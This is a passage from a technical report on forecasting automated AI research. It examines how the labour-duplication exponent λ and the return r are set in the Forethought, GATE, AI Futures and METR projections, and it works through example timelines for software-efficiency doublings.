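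Parts of the software may reach their limits much earlier. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. If these already achieve half the maximum efficiency, they can improve only twofold. Progress in one part also matters less as other parts take up a larger share of compute. If two processes each use half a lab's compute and AI improves only one of them, even unlimited progress in that process can at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce temporary "growth spurts". A lab could therefore measure an r above 1 during a spurt and still see progress slow soon afterwards.

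The feedback loop also takes time. Ord shows that A cannot become infinite at any finite date unless the time each loop takes shrinks towards zero. If each generation of AI takes some minimum time to build, growth can still be faster than exponential, but A stays finite. He thinks it highly unlikely that labs could shorten the loop indefinitely.

This constraint matters most when λ is high. With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.9, ten doublings take about 15 weeks, barely longer than one three-month training run. Progress could be that fast only if most improvements did not require training a new model from scratch. With λ at 0.3, the ten doublings take six years, which is enough time for about two dozen such runs.

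Forethought tried a version of its model in which labs use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training as progress accelerates, and found that its results hardly changed. That version sets no minimum training time. If every doubling had to take at least a month, ten doublings with λ at 0.9 would take 10 months if r were 1.2 and 14 months if r were 0.8. With λ at 0.3, they would still take 6.1 and 9.5 years.

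## How published projections set the duplication parameter

Any projection of AI research after automation needs a number for how strongly progress responds to extra labour. That number is λ, or the product p = λα if experiment compute stays fixed. The main published models put it in different places, and some do not assign it a value.

### Projections that use only the ratio

Eth and Davidson compare growth in the efficiency of AI software with growth in the number of researchers. They estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months, roughly midway between an 8-month doubling in the training efficiency of language models and a 3.6-month doubling in how much text a dollar buys from models of equal quality. In other areas of AI, estimates of the time needed to halve the computing power used for training ranged from 25 days for the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition.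 Because the number of researchers has probably grown more slowly than efficiency, Eth and Davidson expect automated research to accelerate.

That comparison gives r, so the conclusion holds for any positive λ, as long as λ is the same for AI systems as for people. But Eth and Davidson also write that the first fully automated systems could create dramatically more advanced ones within months, and that claim depends on λ. Suppose software doubles every six months, r is 1.2, α is 1 and automation multiplies labour by 100. Ten further doublings would then take 18 days with λ at 0.9 and 13 months with λ at 0.3.

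Cunningham and colleagues work with the ratio too. In their model, progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or compute if

r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of log A) > 1

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. They put the last term at about 6.5, based on the relation between models' scores and the log of their training compute, and assuming that efficiency gains help as much as extra compute. Tripling software efficiency therefore adds about 7 points. They set r at 1, so each point has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, which is the threshold mentioned earlier. They roughly estimate that each point raises it by 9 per cent.

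The threshold is sensitive to r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold annual growth that covers every stage of building a model. If research effort still triples, tenfold growth raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent. The 9 per cent estimate would then be high enough for acceleration, although they think it is probably too high.

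They also suggest estimating the middle term by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by an exponent for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies. They put this exponent at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, just over half of all research spending would have to go to running AI researchers for the term to reach the 15 per cent threshold.

λ appears in their equations but cancels out of the threshold, and they never give it a value. It would still determine what happens on either side of the threshold. At 9 per cent per point, with r at 1 and all outside inputs fixed, each doubling of A would cut its growth rate by 26 per cent if λ is 1 and by 9 per cent if λ is 0.3. Without any help from AI, the cuts would be 50 and 19 per cent. An economy below the threshold could therefore get a good deal of extra progress from AI, but how quickly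 its growth fades depends on λ.

Measuring r during the transition to automated research will also require a value for λ. Cunningham and colleagues get r by dividing growth rates, and they list measurement away from steady growth as future work. Suppose A still triples every year while research effort grows sixfold, and the growth rate of A is rising by 20 per cent a year. Simple division gives an r of 0.61. The earlier correction for unsettled growth gives 0.69 if λ is 1 and 1.39 if λ is 0.2, so the same observations could put r below or above 1.

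### A speed-up drawn separately from duplication

Forethought's simulation, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, does include duplication. Each run starts with the 900-fold increase in labour from the earlier example, in which 30 AI systems replace each researcher and think 30 times as fast. Experiment compute stays fixed. The simulation then draws four quantities at random:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
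|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r, the return to labour alone (λα/β) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p, the response to parallel labour (λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the software ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In 57 per cent of runs, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happen within one year, and in 18 per cent, at least ten years do.

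The median p combines a λ of 0.6 with an α of 0.5. Forethought calls p "less important" because r determines whether progress accelerates, while p affects only how quickly. With r at 2.5, the pace of progress doubles after about 11 doublings of software if p is 0.15, after 6 if p is 0.3 and after 3 if p is 0.6. Forethought plots simulations for three values of each of the other quantities but not for p.

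But p also determines the initial speed-up. If progress responds to labour with a constant elasticity, 900 times the labour makes it 900^p times faster. A speed-up of 8 therefore implies a p of about 0.31, and speed-ups of 2 and 32 imply about 0.10 and 0.51. The medians are consistent, since a p of 0.3 gives a speed-up of 7.7, but individual runs often are not, because the simulation draws the speed-up and p independently. In about 58 per cent of draws, the speed-up differs from 900^p by more than a factor of two, and in about 27 per cent by more than a factor of four. For example, a run can combine a speed-up of 2 with a p of 0.6, which implies a speed-up of 59.

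Separating the two makes p look unimportant. The table shows how long ten doublings of software take if r is 1.2 and software was doubling every three months before automation, which is Forethought's assumption. It leaves out the ceiling, which has little effect this early.

| p | Speed-up fixed at 8 | Speed-up of 900^p | 30 times the copies at 30 times the speed, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.4 months | 9.9 months | 3.0 months |
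| 0.3 | 3.2 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 0.6 | 2.7 months | 11 days | 16 days |

Quadrupling p shortens the wait by only a fifth if the speed-up is fixed, but by a factor of 27 if the speed-up depends on p. In the last column, λ applies only to the extra copies, which weakens the effect of p, but the wait still varies almost sixfold.

Forethought defends drawing r and p independently on the grounds that the best evidence concerns r, but this defence does not cover the speed-up. Forethought does suggest that the speed-up might fall short of what the exponents imply, because earlier AI systems may already have found many of the easy improvements. Its median exponents imply a speed-up of 15, and it chose a median of 8 partly to be conservative. With its β of 0.25, earlier systems would explain the whole difference only if they had improved software about 13-fold beyond what growing staff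 and compute would have sustained. A modeller who expects such an effect could add noise around the speed-up that p implies, and high speed-ups would still tend to occur in the same runs as high values of p.

Most of Forethought's evidence on the speed-up is also evidence about p. When asked directly about the effect of the 900-fold increase, five AI researchers gave answers that Forethought converts to a tenfold speed-up of software progress, which implies a p of 0.34. Their estimates for separate sources of speed-up implied a 28-fold speed-up and a p of 0.49. These are guesses about a situation nobody has experienced, but Forethought could have used them directly to set its distribution for p.

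In interviews for *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast, researchers expected to progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. This implies an exponent on compute, λ(1−α), of about 0.22. Adding a p of 0.3 gives a λ of 0.52 and an α of 0.58, close to the values Forethought uses.

The evidence on r is also less separate from p than the defence implies, because p contains α. Forethought starts with the ratio of software growth to researcher growth, which it estimates at about 4 after adjusting for better capabilities and post-training. It lowers this to 3 because experiment compute grew in the past but stays fixed in the simulation. It then makes two more reductions, for the fixed scale of hardware and for returns that worsen over time, to reach 1.2.

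The size of the cut for compute should depend on α and on how fast experiments grew. If α is 0.5 and experiments grew as fast as staff, half of the growth in research input came from compute, so the 4 should fall to 2 instead of 3. With the same later cuts, the median r would then be about 0.8, and the chance that progress accelerates at the start would fall from 58 to 39 per cent. Forethought's smaller cut is consistent with an α of 0.5 only if experiments grew about a third as fast as staff. Forethought argues that labs could not run many more experiments at the scale of their largest models, because those models grew along with the compute. That may be right, but a run with a higher α should usually also have a higher r, and independent draws cannot produce this pattern.

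### Duplication in spending and in coding

The GATE model, from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the whole economy. In the model, AI automates work, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. *GATE* (2025) uses the idea production function twice, for hardware and for software, with research spending as the input in each. It writes the fishing-out exponent as φ, but with the sign convention this report uses for β, not Jones's.

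For software, λ is 0.14 and β is 0.32. Epoch AI gets this λ by multiplying the estimate of about 0.4 for the chess engine Stockfish by 0.35, assuming that 1 per cent more spending brings about 0.35 per cent more research labour. Doubling research spending therefore raises the growth rate of software efficiency by only 10 per cent.

This use of the Stockfish estimate has two problems. First, *GATE* describes the 0.4 as a return to human labour, but Erdil and colleagues measured input by the number of tests on Stockfish's shared computers, so the conversion from money to people starts from the wrong unit. Second, the β of 0.32 comes from dividing 0.4 by 1.25, an approximate r for several areas of software, but the Stockfish data gave an r of 0.825 and a β of 0.476.

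The conversion to spending also lowers the return r, from 1.25 per unit of labour to 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44, per dollar. Sustaining *GATE*'s initial software growth of 70 per cent a year would require research spending to rise about fivefold every year. A low return per dollar makes sense while labs compete for a limited number of people, since much of the extra money goes into salaries. It makes less sense once AI systems do the research, because a lab can then buy more labour by renting more chips. If research labour rose in proportion to spending, λ would go back to 0.4 and r to 1.25. *GATE* suggests lowering λ to represent human bottlenecks, but λ stays constant within a run, so these bottlenecks remain in the model even after AI has replaced the people responsible for them.

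*GATE*'s limit on software efficiency adds to the fishing out. It multiplies growth by the fraction of the logarithmic distance to the maximum that remains. At the start, a maximum of 10,000 times today's efficiency raises the effective β from 0.32 to 0.43 and lowers r per unit of labour from 1.25 to 0.93. An analyst who assumes an r of 1.25 for *GATE* would therefore expect more acceleration from software alone than the equations allow.

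Users can change λ in an online version of the model, and *GATE* considers values from 0.0625 to 1. If spending rose tenfold, software growth would rise by 15 per cent at the bottom of this range, 38 per cent at the default of 0.14 and 900 per cent at the top. But changing λ alone leaves β at 0.32, so r per dollar also changes, from 0.2 at the bottom of the range to 3.1 at the top. To vary only duplication, a user has to change β in proportion to λ and adjust θ so that software growth still starts at the right rate. One parameter table in *GATE* lists 0.0625 as the default λ for software, apparently by mistake, because the text and the calculation of θ both use 0.14. Entering 0.0625 without adjusting θ would make software growth start at 12 per cent a year instead of 70.

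The choice of λ in GATE illustrates why Epoch AI says that the model's outputs are conditional on their assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts, and that the model's numerical predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative ones.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and how quickly superintelligence might follow. It applies a duplication exponent of about 0.5 to coding labour alone, which converts parallel workers into an equivalent amount of faster work. The model then combines the result with experiment compute, which has its own exponent of 0.65, to calculate how many experiments a lab can complete. Doubling coders and compute together raises experiment output by 41 to 57 per cent, depending on their weights. The model's λ of 0.5 is therefore a different quantity from Forethought's 0.6, which applies to labour and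 compute combined.

Coding labour and compute are slight complements in the model, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so fixed compute eventually limits what extra coders can achieve. If coding labour starts with half the weight and then rises 900-fold, experiment output would rise 2.6-fold with an exponent on coding labour of 0.3, 4.4-fold with an exponent of 0.5 and 13-fold with an exponent of 1. Without this limit, the increases would be 2.8-fold, 5.5-fold and 30-fold.

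The AI Futures Project models research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, separately. An AI system with better taste gets more from the same number of experiments, and duplication does not reduce that gain. λ therefore matters most in the years when AI mainly adds coding labour. At the model's median, AI had raised coding labour 1.8-fold by the start of 2026, which an exponent of 0.5 reduces to 1.34-fold. The AI Futures Project now expects full automation of coding three to five years later than it did under its previous model, in large part because it expects smaller speed-ups before then.

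METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies this model and uses deliberately conservative assumptions. It gives late 2032 as the median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research and development. In most of its simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times as high as before. The two models reach dramatic results with different structures, which gives some reassurance about the general direction. Their agreement provides little evidence about λ, because compute keeps growing in METR's simulations and can produce much of the progress by itself.

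### Drawing the parameters together

A forecaster who wants a simulation to reflect uncertainty about λ should draw r and λ first and then calculate β as λ/r. Past growth rates provide evidence about r, which independent draws of λ and β would discard. For example, the half-Cauchy priors for the four software fields gave r a 90 per cent range of 0.027 to 37.5 before any data were used.

Narrower distributions do not solve the problem. If λ and β are drawn independently from log-uniform distributions between 0.2 and 1, r has a 90 per cent range of 0.33 to 3.0. Half the runs will have an r below 1, however fast software has grown relative to research effort.

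If compute is a separate input, the forecaster also needs to draw α, and β then follows from the past growth rates of labour, compute and software:

β = λ(α g_L + (1−α) g_C) / g

Dividing λα by this β gives the return to labour with compute fixed, which is the r in Forethought's simulation. It rises with α and does not depend on λ. A simple check is to sort the finished runs by λ and compare the share that accelerate at each value. If λ is the same for people and AI, and labour grows in proportion to A after automation, this share should be about the same at every λ. If it rises with λ, the simulation probably did not adjust β. If λ changes when AI takes over, β should keep the value calculated for people, for the reason given in the previous section. The share can then change.

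The initial speed-up should use the same draws of λ and α. If automation provides n times as many researchers, each thinking s times as fast, the speed-up is n^(λα) × s^α. Survey answers about the speed-up can help choose the distribution for λα, but they should not also supply a separate draw. All of these models apply the same exponent even to an enormous increase in labour, but Trammell points out that a lab can use only so many researchers at once. A forecaster who accepts this point can also draw an upper limit for n, beyond which extra copies add nothing until better tools raise the limit.

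Finally, projections should give separate results for several values of λ. The table below gives the time for ten doublings after automation, assuming that software was doubling every three months beforehand, α is 0.5, and a lab gets 30 times as many researchers who think 30 times as fast. As before, r is the return to labour with compute fixed. The calculation leaves out training runs and the ceiling on efficiency.

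| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 3.8 months | 2.6 months | 1.6 months |
| r = 1.2 | 3.0 months | 1.7 months | 0.8 months |
| r = 1.8 | 2.6 months | 1.3 months | 0.5 months |

Raising λ from 0.3 to 1 shortens the wait by a factor of 2.4 to 5, depending on the row. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.8 shortens it by a factor of 1.4 to 3. A forecaster who varied only r would leave out the larger source of uncertainty about the wait.

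The comparison changes over a longer stretch of progress. With r at 0.8, thirty doublings take about 1.2 years at all three values of λ, because a higher λ makes progress faster at first but also makes it slow down sooner. With r at 1.8, thirty doublings take 5.3 months if λ is 0.3 and 20 days if λ is 1. Simulation results should therefore include the time to several levels of A, since a single level could make λ look irrelevant.
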